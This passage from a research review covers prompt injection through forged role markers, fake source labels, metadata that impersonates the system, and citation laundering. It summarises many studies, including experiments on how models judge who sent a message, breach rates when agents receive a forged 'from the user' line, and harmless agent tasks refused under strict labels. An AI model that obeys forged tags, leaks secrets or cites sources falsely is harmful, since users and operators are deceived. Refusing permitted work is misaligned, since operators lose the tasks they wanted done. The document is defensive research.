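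The disagreement is smaller than it appears in the summaries. Ye and colleagues list style, plain statements of source, and position in the text as misleading cues. Their probe's reading for "system" falls steadily as a token gets further from the start of the input, even when real system tags are inserted. This fits the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) call the real tag "just one signal among many" in a later account of their work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*. A mixture of cues fits all of these results. Style alone fits the tests that varied only the wording, but it doesn't explain the "Who said what" result for Gemini or the gap between real and look-alike tokens.

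### How training moves a model from one cue to another

To see how a model comes to rely on one cue or another, Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on an artificial language. It has no meaning, only token frequencies. User messages draw their tokens from one probability distribution and tool messages from another. A reply to a user draws from a third distribution and a reply to a tool from a fourth, so the model can predict a reply well only if it can tell who sent the message before it. Training had three phases:

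1. **Pretraining.** In 90% of the documents, messages ran together without any markers. In the other 10%, markers made of ordinary tokens separated them. These documents stand in for web text, which has some structure but no special tokens.
2. **Instruction tuning.** Special tokens marked every message, and the wording always matched the role.
3. **Adversarial training.** In half of the documents, some user or tool messages had the other role's wording, while the correct reply still followed the true role.

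The researchers then checked whether the model's predictions fitted a reply to the true sender. The table gives the typical result.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | Right | Right |
| Another role's wording | Wrong | Right |
| Forged markers, original wording | Right | Wrong |
| Forged markers and another role's wording | Wrong | Wrong |

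After instruction tuning, the model attended almost entirely to nearby content and inferred the sender from wording. Adversarial training made wording unreliable, so attention shifted to the latest role word that seemed to open a message, regardless of whether a special token or an ordinary one came before it. Markers made of ordinary tokens had always been accurate in pretraining, and neither of the later phases contained any. In terms of the hand-built network's formula, nothing in those phases pushed *η* towards 0.

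The combined attack was only slightly less successful after the adversarial training. Someone who tested the model only with misleading wording would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

A toy model with invented word frequencies might not behave like a real one, so Edelman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on "Who said what" questions with misleading wording and another on questions with forged markers. They then tested both copies and the original on attacks that neither copy had seen in training. The table shows how often each model named the correct sender.

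| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading wording | Trained on forged markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading wording | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist every attack of the kind it had trained on, even in forms it had not seen before, but almost none of this resistance carried over to the other kind. The only transfer was in the copy trained on misleading wording, which scored 36.2% on forged markers in other formats but still failed every time on markers in Qwen's own format. The experiment tested whether the model could name the sender, so it doesn't show how either copy would behave as an agent.

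### Recognising a role and acting on it

Even a model that identifies every sender correctly may not give the right one priority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose, with one in the system message and the other in the user's message. All eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

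The researchers also put both instructions in a single user message to test the effect of the system role. Putting an instruction in the system role made three models, including Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b, more likely to follow it over the other instruction. It made three others less likely to do so and had almost no effect on the remaining two. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, has a chat template with no separate system role, which may explain its result.

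Llama-3.1-8B nearly always followed the user's instruction, yet a classifier that read its activations just before the reply could predict which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy. Predictions based only on which instructions conflicted and how they were phrased were 80% accurate. The researchers then tried to change the outcome of four of the conflicts by adding a fixed pattern to the activations. One pattern raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%.

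A role probe can read a distinction accurately without identifying what drives the model's behaviour. The rewording test, in which Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed a change in what the model did, is therefore stronger evidence than their correlations.

Other features of the input can outweigh a genuine chat role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied their position, their chat role and a text label naming their source. They collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open-weight models, most of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

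Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, depending on the model and setting, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. Moving an instruction across a message boundary can therefore reverse the outcome without changing its wording.

Laddha and colleagues also put an operator's policy first, in the system message or its equivalent, and a conflicting line from a user, a tool or a saved note after it. Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of these conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages, followed it in 63% and 76%. These figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction. The model families differ in other ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show that the training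 caused the gap.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the same policy worked better as labelled text in a user message than in the real system message, by 6 to 49 points across every model and setting. This may be due to the policy's position rather than a typed label carrying more authority than a real role. Chat templates put tool descriptions in the system message, so moving the policy also changes its position relative to them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no model did worse with the policy in the system message.

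A change of language can also serve as a boundary. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) found in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the conflicting instruction was in a different language, with an average gain of 3.0 points.

None of these three studies used forged markers, and all of them measured which instruction the model followed, not who it identified as the sender. They show that genuine roles influence models unevenly even when nobody is attacking. A developer who sees a model obey a web page therefore can't tell from that alone whether the model mistook the page for its user or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway.

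### Whether more adversarial training would settle it

Developers might only need to train on more attacks, and the Qwen3.5-27B results partly support this. The copy trained on forged markers rejected every unseen style of marker in the test, including Qwen's own, so it had learned more than a list of known forgeries. Edelman and colleagues trained each copy on only one kind of attack, and a single copy trained on both might well have resisted both. The researchers accept that future models may stop falling for the forgeries they describe.

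The hand-built network also shows that training can teach a model to stop counting look-alikes only if the data includes conversations that contain them, with the true role as the correct answer.

It is hard to know when the training data cover enough cases. Wang and colleagues removed one shortcut and found another, and they expect this to continue as long as the real signal stays weak. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues point out that adding edge cases to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model learns the secure rule. A good test score doesn't confirm that it has, because a model with the wrong rule can also score well if the test leaves out the cues that would expose it.

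Progress against forged reasoning since then is a mixed precedent. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models now mostly resist it, but seem to do so by distrusting their own reasoning when it doesn't sound like them. If so, these models still judge by style, and a better imitation might fool them.

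## Source tags on incoming text: whether true ones are heeded and false ones believed

Besides role markers, incoming text often carries source tags, such as sender envelopes, wrappers that mark text as untrusted, reliability ratings for news sites, and metadata that a retrieval system attaches to a document.

A source tag protects an agent only if the model acts on genuine tags and can tell them from forged ones. These abilities are separate. A model may follow every genuine tag and follow forged ones just as readily, or it may resist forgeries only because it ignores all tags.

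### Untrusted text in a tool result

The instruction hierarchy gives tool output no authority, so a developer might expect models to be most careful with text that arrives as a tool result. Gros and Gleave (2026), of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested this idea in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They had models judge other models' answers, which may contain text meant to manipulate the judge. Some prompts put the answer in the user's message, and others presented it as the result of a made-up tool call. The tool tag was genuine in the sense that the developer's software wrote it, and the attacker controlled only the answer.

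Gros and Gleave tested seven models on three tasks: marking school maths answers right or wrong, scoring replies from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two replies. For each combination of model, task and prompt layout, three other models searched for attack strings in 18 runs total, so the search effort was roughly equal across layouts. They then tried the best string from each run on 60 new questions.

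They made 60 comparisons between layouts with and without the tool result. Attacks succeeded more often with the tool result in 29 of them and less often in one, and the other 30 showed no clear difference. On maths grading, attacks succeeded more often with the tool result in 17 of 21 comparisons. The table gives the average attack success rate on that task, with the grading instructions always in the system message. The warning told the judge that the answer was untrusted and might contain an attempt to manipulate the verdict.

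| Model | User message | Tool result | User message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

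The warning nearly stopped attacks on GPT-5.4 when the answer was in the user's message, but made no difference when the answer was in a tool result. Putting the answer in a tool result clearly helped only Gemma-4-26B, and only when the prompt also contained the warning.

Gros and Gleave suspect that training is the cause, because tool results in training are usually accurate. Many of the successful strings contained a claim that someone had already checked the answer. A model may have learned to ignore instructions in tool results but still accept their factual claims, and a grader that accepts a false claim gives the wrong mark without following any injected instruction. If so, a developer who puts untrusted text in the tool role to isolate it would make the model less likely to follow the text's instructions but more likely to accept its claims.

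The tests covered only attack strings that had to work unchanged on every question, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the attacks' success rate with the tool result fell from 97% to 27%, and the gap between layouts shrank. The attacker models had not searched for strings that worked against the reasoning version, so 27% may be too low.

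### Reliability ratings and the verdicts they change

A tool tag is a crude signal because it covers both accurate and hostile text. Fact-checking systems often use a more specific one, a rating of each source's reliability. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) introduces TrustSwap, a test of how models use such ratings. The model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a source name and a label such as HIGH or LOW. It gives a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), its confidence, and a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence. The test then swaps the HIGH and LOW labels, leaves the evidence and source names unchanged, and runs the model again.

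Su and colleagues argue that the labels should affect a model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, while the content of the evidence should decide the verdict. The models met the first half of this standard. Their confidence and search requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, so the models treat the labels as signs of reliability.

The Qwen3 models also changed 4% to 23% of their verdicts after the swap, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model, changed 16% to 50%. These figures cover only claims where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap.

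Most changes were to or from "not enough information", which a cautious operator might accept when the only sources have low ratings. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to defend. One claim held that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of John Lewis, the civil rights leader. The evidence included a Facebook post in which the church's pastor referred to distancing. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judged the claim supported with 95% confidence when the post was labelled LOW, and refuted with the same confidence when the label was changed to HIGH. The second verdict was correct, but the text had already supported it under the LOW label. Such reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changes on the main dataset.

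A prompt that stated the intended rule increased the number of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 cases. This is weak evidence against stating the rule, because the same prompt also advised models against committing to a verdict when they had only low-trust evidence. Nearly all of the increase examined in detail came from models withholding a verdict. Training on each claim with both sets of labels and the same correct verdict reduced the changes by 13% for the 4B model on the main dataset. It had no detectable effect on the 8B model and did not reduce reversals in either model.

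TrustSwap puts false values where the system writes its own labels, so it shows what an attacker who could change those labels would gain, but not whether a model would accept a rating written in a web page's own text. Labels can also draw a model's citations away from the content those citations should reflect.

### A true label and a forged one in the same message

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested both abilities in one experiment. An attacking agent sent messages to a target agent over a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks. The messages asked the target to install a tool that would leak a decoy file. The attacker had valid access to the channel, so its messages arrived legitimately and the target had to decide what to do with them.

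In the experiment, the harness added either a weak label, which only identified the message as coming from the agent-to-agent channel, or a strong one, which described the sender as a remote agent and its message as untrusted input. A statement in the system prompt reinforced the strong label. In half the runs, the attacker also began its message with one line claiming that the message came directly from the user. The genuine label stayed in place, so the model saw the true statement of origin before the false one.

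Han ran each of the four combinations 20 times on 15 pairings of three agent programs with five models, for a total of 1,200 runs. The main measure was the breach rate, the share of runs in which the target did anything other than refuse the malicious request. A run counted as a breach even if the agent program blocked the action. Of all runs, 49.2% were breaches and 28.3% leaked the file.

| Agent program | Genuine label | Breach rate, no forgery | Breach rate, forged user line |
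| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Weak | 42% | 49% |
| Claude Code | Strong | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | Weak | 69% | 86% |
| OpenClaw | Strong | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | Weak | 72% | 71% |
| Hermes | Strong | 34% | 52% |

Without a forgery, models heeded the strong label in all three programs. With no label at all, Han measured breach rates of 74% for Claude Code and 84% for OpenClaw. Those runs took place on different days from the labelled ones, so some of the difference between them may have other causes. A smaller check alternated unlabelled and weakly labelled runs within one day but did not include the strong label. With the weak label, breach rates were 17 points lower on Claude Code and 10 points lower on OpenClaw, but neither difference was statistically significant.

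On Claude Code, the forged line removed the strong label's whole advantage over the weak one. On OpenClaw, it raised the breach rate under the weak label, while the rate under the strong label fell from 28% to 23%, a drop that could easily be chance. Taking all the runs together, Han estimates an interaction odds ratio of 2.10 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.98), which means the forged line multiplied the odds of a breach by about twice as large a factor under the strong label as under the weak one.

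The 39-point rise on Claude Code is an average, and the change varied widely between models. The rise was 75 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 70 for Kimi-K2.7-Code, while Qwen3.8-Max showed no change. Each model's figure compares two sets of only 20 runs. The agent programs also differ in where they place the label, what else is in the prompt and which actions they block, so the experiment can't show why OpenClaw's label survived.

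Other text in the prompt could outweigh even a genuine label. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Claude Code, the strong label kept the breach rate to 10%, but the rate rose to 80% when the prompt also contained a stored memory of the same kind of task succeeding.

Heeding a true label can also lead a model to refuse harmless work. Han gave two of the programs harmless tasks over the same channel, including a request to register a calculator service. With the strong label, every run on OpenClaw succeeded. On Claude Code, GLM-5.3 went from completing all 20 registrations to refusing all 20, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completion rate fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because the program's file protection stopped it. The label was true, since the requests did come from a remote agent, but the operator might have wanted the work done.

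Han argues that a statement about where a message came from is part of the message's text, so it can't prove that it is true. The label's wording can make a model more suspicious, but it gives the model no way to check who sent a message. The forgery was a single fixed line, and an attacker who adapted it to each program might have done better. Han did not test signed messages and does not extend the conclusion to them.

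### What keeps an outsider from writing an envelope

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such an envelope in use with nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agent framework wraps each inbound message in metadata giving the sender's identity, channel, time and routing. The model is instructed to trust only this envelope for a message's origin and authority, and to ignore anything in the message that merely looks like metadata. Separate labels mark display names, quoted messages and tool output as untrusted.

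In an earlier red-team exercise by other researchers, a stranger took over an agent by changing their display name to match its owner's. This design prevents that trick from producing a false envelope if the framework identifies senders by account rather than display name.

An outsider can still type a look-alike envelope inside a message. Maiti calls the envelopes "cryptographically structured" but doesn't describe a key, a signature or any software check that verifies one. In the design as described, the only defence against a typed copy is the instruction to ignore look-alikes, which the model has to apply correctly every time.

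Maiti accepts that this is the most brittle of the system's four layers of defence, because it depends on the model following instructions. The other three limit the damage if a forged envelope succeeds, by keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, isolating its computer, and restricting where it can send data. Maiti reports that untrusted-content labels reduced compliance with injected instructions, but gives no success rates for forged envelopes.

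### Forged metadata, retrieved records and policy checks

*Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (Zhu, 2026) directly compares genuine and forged tags in retrieval metadata, using two models. A retrieved document contained a fake password or key, and the system instructions said not to reveal such values. Zhu added a note of official authority, either from the system or in the document's own text, and ran each version 200 times. Neither model disclosed the secret without the note.

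Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a low setting, disclosed the secret in 87% of trials when the note came from the system and in none when it came from the document, so it heeded the genuine tag and ignored the forged one. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed the secret in 15% of trials with the system's note and 25% with the document's, so it gave the forged tag at least as much weight as the genuine one. Testing only forged tags would have shown that Gemini ignored them, but not that it heeded genuine ones.

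Gemini did not tell them apart consistently. In a pipeline modeled on a common retrieval framework, a forged official note led to no disclosures in one set of 200 trials, but to disclosures in 29% of trials in a rerun.

Forged metadata can also be hard to filter, because it contains no command. One detector in Zhu's study caught 73% of conventional injections but 2% of the metadata-like ones. An explicit instruction that labels inside documents are data and can't change system policy cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's disclosure rate from 19.0% to 0.2%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so this doesn't show how well the instruction would work against someone trying to get around it.

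*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) studied systems in which one agent plans a task, another carries it out and a third checks the result. The injected text reached the planner disguised as a tool output, a retrieved document or a compliance requirement. Across nine models and 3,479 runs, GPT-5 had the highest reported attack success rate, at 68% overall. Its rate was 90% for attacks that replaced the user's goal and 40% for those that planted false facts. The overall rate was 57% for Qwen-Plus and 0% for DeepSeek-R1.

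These rates count an attack as successful only if the critic reported that the plan had drifted or become unsafe, so they don't measure how often a model treated the disguised text as genuine. A critic that detects more of these problems raises the success rate, and the critic ran on the same model as the planner. This weakens Wang's conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable.

Attacks can likewise succeed even when the rate is low. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had rates close to zero, yet their plans changed considerably. Two other judges scored how well the plans matched the user's goal, from 0 to 1. Attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama, compared with 1.00 for plans made without an attack. One of the judges was Llama-3.3-70B, so it was not independent of the Llama runs.

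DeepSeek-R1's plans did not change at all, which looks like real resistance, although two plans from the same model would normally differ a little even without an attack. PlanFlip also does not test the same request without the false claim about its origin, so its results show that text presented as a record or a policy can redirect a plan, but not how much the presentation contributes.

### A tag that counts for more is worth more to a forger

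Developers want models to give weight to source tags, but anyone who can imitate a tag convincingly gets the same weight for their own text. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, state this argument mathematically. Let *T* be the whole text that a model reads, and let *g*(*T*) be the extra weight it gives to a suggested answer because of where the answer seems to come from. Kawada and Kellis measure *g* in log-odds, so a value of 1 multiplies the odds of the suggested answer against any other by about 2.7. Because *g* depends only on *T*, an outsider who can produce the same *T* gets the same extra weight.

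The model can avoid this problem only by relying on something the outsider can't write. A real special token would qualify if the software kept outsiders from inserting it and the model ignored every look-alike. Gemini came close in Zhu's controlled comparison, where the genuine note had a large effect and the forged one had none. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not, and training it to give authority notes more weight could also make forged ones more effective.

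Han's results show that this trade-off isn't inevitable in practice. On Claude Code, the forged line raised the breach rate by 7 points under the weak label and 39 under the strong one, as expected from the argument. On OpenClaw, it raised the rate by 17 points under the weak label and not at all under the strong one. A stronger label can also make a model less likely to accept anything in a message, including a false claim about its sender, and a developer can't know in advance which effect will dominate.

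The usual response is to authenticate the tag outside the text. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a message authentication code, a short value that software computes from a tool's output with a secret key. Other software checks the value before relying on the tag, and anyone without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid one. *ROPE* (2026), a defence against indirect prompt injection, determines each entry's origin from the identity the platform stamps on it and never reads the entry's own description of itself. Platform records of what an agent stores in memory follow the same principle.

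A model may still act on a tag that a check has found to be false if nothing enforces the result. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, some models often requested an action even when the proof of authorisation was invalid. None of those actions went through when every tool call had to pass a check outside the model.

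## When a model is asked to name its sources: false citations, changed labels and omissions

A model that answers a question from several documents usually adds its own source tags, such as a bracketed number after each sentence. Readers use these citations to check an answer without trusting the model, so an attacker who can influence the citations can make a false statement look well sourced. MITRE's *Citations*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation of material the attacker supplied.

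### How a model produces a citation

Many systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's input, each with an identifier such as S1 or S2. The prompt instructs the model to put an identifier after each claim. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) explains that the identifier is usually a token that the model predicts like any other, and the software turns it into a link. In another design, the system drafts the whole answer and adds citations in a second pass.

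Neither design requires the identifier to refer to the document that led to the claim. The software can keep an accurate platform record of where S2 came from and confirm that S2 was in the input. But it has no record of which document the model used for a particular sentence, so the citation is only the model's statement of which one it used.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what this statement depends on. They asked simple factual questions, each once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

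score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" is the preference with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the preference with the unrelated one, and "patched" is the preference after the copy. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the tendency to cite.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. For a question about the capital of Uganda, changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in a process parallel to the one that produces the answer.

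Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers. This result comes from one small model and short questions with a single document, and it concerns whether the model cites at all. In a harder test with several documents, the same change raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%, so choosing between documents must involve more than these components.

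Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied that choice in a stronger model, GPT-5.4. They took 113 pairs of pages from real search sessions, where both pages in a pair supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, and had the model answer again with everything else unchanged. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), while the total number of citations did not rise. The rewrites also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not be the only cause.

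The structured version was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to receive at least one citation, but this could be chance. When Selvam and Ghosh reran a subset of the tests with identical inputs, the page went from cited to uncited, or the reverse, in 15% of cases. A missing citation in one answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the page.

### Support, causation and trustworthiness

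Suppose a model answers that a club meets on Tuesday and cites the club's website. A reader might conclude that the website supports the claim, that the model got the claim from the website, and that the website is reliable. Any of these can be false while the others are true. The model may have taken the day from an email and cited the website because it also lists Tuesday. Or the model may have taken the day from the website, which is a year out of date.

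In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this kind of test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a control. The model answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then took four words from one of its sentences, added them to a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again, leaving the originally cited passage in the input. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman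 television episode.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web text. The control rate was effectively zero, because without the added words the model's input and answer would be unchanged.

The altered passage contained some of the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan accept this objection and did not check the cases by hand. But the model had given the answer before those words were added, so the new citation doesn't reliably show where the answer came from.

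Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None had a detectably lower rate than the original, and one was 3.0 points worse on the web-text questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. All models received fixed passages, so the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.

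The trustworthiness of a source is a separate problem, because a model can cite a page that it used and that supports the claim, even when the page only repeats a rumour. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of five pages about invented subjects. In 100 of the sets, all five pages ultimately depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of these cases. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models did so in 0% to 5%, and still accepted 79% to 100% of claims backed by independent primary records.

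Some of the good results had little to do with tracing sources. Jiao and colleagues rewrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so that only the pages' references to one another showed whether they shared an origin. With the rewritten pages, GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims with a shared origin and 93 of 100 with two independent origins. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 68 and 75. Before the rewrite, Haiku had avoided the weak claims because the original source sounded doubtful, not because it noticed that the other pages were copies.

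Jiao and colleagues call this failure citation laundering, although it involves no attacker and no false label. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) uses the same phrase for citing a related source that is too weak to support a claim as worded. Only Guo's use of the phrase involves relabelling, in an attack where a false claim from one document ends up with a citation to another.

### A false claim with a trusted citation

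In CiteShade, the attacker controls one of three sources that a model reads before answering. The other two are genuine and contain the evidence for the correct answer. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer and cite a chosen genuine source for it. The attacker can't change the question, the prompt, the model or the other sources.

Guo tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. Most of the questions require combining facts from several sources. Laundering in the full sense has four conditions:

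- The answer contains the attacker's wrong answer.
- The answer cites the chosen trusted source.
- The trusted source contains no evidence for the wrong answer.
- The attacker's source influenced the answer more than any other source did.

The citation laundering rate is the share of questions that meet the conditions on the answer, the citation and the evidence. Anyone with the sources and the output can calculate it. The causal rate also requires the condition on influence, which Guo measures by deleting one source at a time and running the model again:

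Δ*ᵢ* = KL( *p*(· | *Q*, *S*) ‖ *p*(· | *Q*, *S* without *Sᵢ*) )

*Q* is the question, *S* is the set of sources, and *p* is the model's probability distribution over the words of the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Guo sums it over the whole answer, excluding the citation markers. A large Δ*ᵢ* therefore means that the answer's content would probably have been different without source *i*.

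For the attack to work, the search must retrieve the attacker's source, and the model must accept its false claim and attach the trusted source's marker to it. Getting the model to cite the trusted source was harder than getting it to answer wrongly. On the reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a plausible false document by itself produced the wrong answer for 55% of the MultiModalQA questions, but the model credited the false claim to the trusted source (laundering) for only 1%.

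The strongest version with no instruction to the model raised the rate of wrong answers on the same questions from 1% to 68% and the rate of laundering from 0% to 13%, so most of the wrong answers didn't cite the source the attacker had chosen. The table gives the MultiModalQA results for all six models. Its last column covers a conventional prompt injection that openly tells the model what to answer and cite.

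| Model | Cites the trusted source with no attack | Wrong answers, no instruction | Laundering, no instruction | Laundering, explicit instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |

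Qwen2-VL-2B gave the wrong answer about half the time but almost never cited anything in the expected format, so there were almost no citations to corrupt. Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites, not on its size or accuracy. The Qwen2-VL-2B results fit this conclusion, but the other models' results fit it less well. Without an attack, Gemma-4-E4B cited the trusted source much less often than Qwen3-8B did, yet its laundering rate under the attack without instructions was seven times as high. Gemma also followed explicit instructions most readily, so how readily a model follows instructions may matter as much as how readily it cites.

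The HotpotQA rates should be corrected for answers that met the criteria with no attack. On that dataset, Qwen3-8B had a laundering rate of 13% before the attack and 19% under the version without instructions, so the attack added only 6 percentage points. The scoring checks for the wrong answer anywhere in the output, so it would also count a sentence that rejects that answer. On MultiModalQA, no model's rate exceeded 3% without an attack.

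Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the rates. Guo's main tests put the sources in an order that favoured the attacker. With another order, laundering by explicit instruction on the reference model fell from 13% to 3%. Guo argues that attackers can often influence the order indirectly, but they can't set it directly under the study's assumptions. Guo also prepared the false documents against the reference model and reused them unchanged on the other five, so documents prepared for each model might have succeeded more often.

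The main tests also guaranteed that the model would be given the attacker's source. In a separate check with about 500 documents, an ordinary search returned the false document in its top five results for 97% of questions. A real collection could be far larger, and a system that supplied twenty sources instead of three would give the model more alternatives to the false one.

### Thirteen laundered answers, five of them caused by the attacker's source

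The 13% laundering rate means that on 13 of 100 questions, the reference model gave the attacker's wrong answer and cited the trusted source, which offered no evidence for it. Guo then deleted each source in turn to see which one had influenced the answer most.

The most influential source was the attacker's in 5 of the 13 cases and the trusted one that the model cited in 7. In the remaining case, it was neither. The causal laundering rate is therefore 5%, less than half the nominal rate of 13%. Both figures are rough because there were only 100 questions. The 13 cases, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 21%.

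By Guo's definition, the citations in the 7 cases are honest because they name the most influential source. But a reader would still see a false statement cited to a document that doesn't support it. A source can shape an answer without supplying its central claim, for example by providing the surrounding names and background. Δ*ᵢ* measures influence on the whole answer, so it can't distinguish this kind of influence from influence on the false claim alone.

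Guo also measured influence on the wrong answer specifically, by testing how much less likely that answer became after deleting each source. The attacker's source had the most influence in all 20 successful cases of each of five simpler attacks. Deleting it made the wrong answer less likely by a factor of roughly 50 to 120, while deleting any other source made almost no difference. The published figures don't include this measurement for the attack behind the 13 cases.

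The two measures can give very different results. For an attack that used a single false statement, the attacker's source had the most influence on the wrong answer in all 20 cases tested, but it had the most influence on the whole answer in only 2 of 6 laundering cases. The 5% figure may therefore understate how often the attacker's document was responsible for the false claim. It is still the better measure of how often the model cited one source when another had shaped most of the answer.

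### Checking citations after the model has written them

An obvious defence is to check whether each cited source supports its claim. Guo had a separate language model do this, and it rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers. But it also rejected 29 of 49 answers that the reference model had written, with citations, when there was no attack. That is a false-positive rate of 0.59, so an operator who hid every rejected answer would hide most of these normal answers too.

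Many of the rejected sentences only stated where information came from, so they contained no claim to check. Guo treats all 29 rejections as the checker's errors, but some may have been correct. The reference model answered only 46% of the questions correctly without an attack, so some of its citations may have accompanied wrong answers that the sources didn't support.

Guo also argues that support checking can't work in principle, because it reads only the cited source and so can't find the source that caused the answer. This is true, but a reader who only needs to know whether the cited source supports the claim doesn't need the cause. The high rejection rate is a more practical problem. A better checker might reduce it, though even a perfect one would accept a true claim that cites a source the model never used.

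Guo's own defence uses the deletion test. It takes the greatest influence of any source and subtracts the influence of the cited one:

gap = max Δ*ᵢ* − Δ_cited

The gap is zero if the cited source had the most influence. If it is above a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and asks the model to answer again. Guo set the threshold so that about 95% of answers written without an attack would have a gap at or below it. For the reference model, this threshold was zero.

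The defence caught 10 of the 13 laundered answers produced by explicit instruction, a recall of 0.77, and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the other answers with citations. For the attack without instructions, it caught 6 of 13, a recall of 0.46, with 15.2% false positives. It caught the five cases in which the attacker's source had the most influence and the one in which neither the attacker's source nor the cited source did. It can't catch the other 7 with this measure, because their gap is zero.

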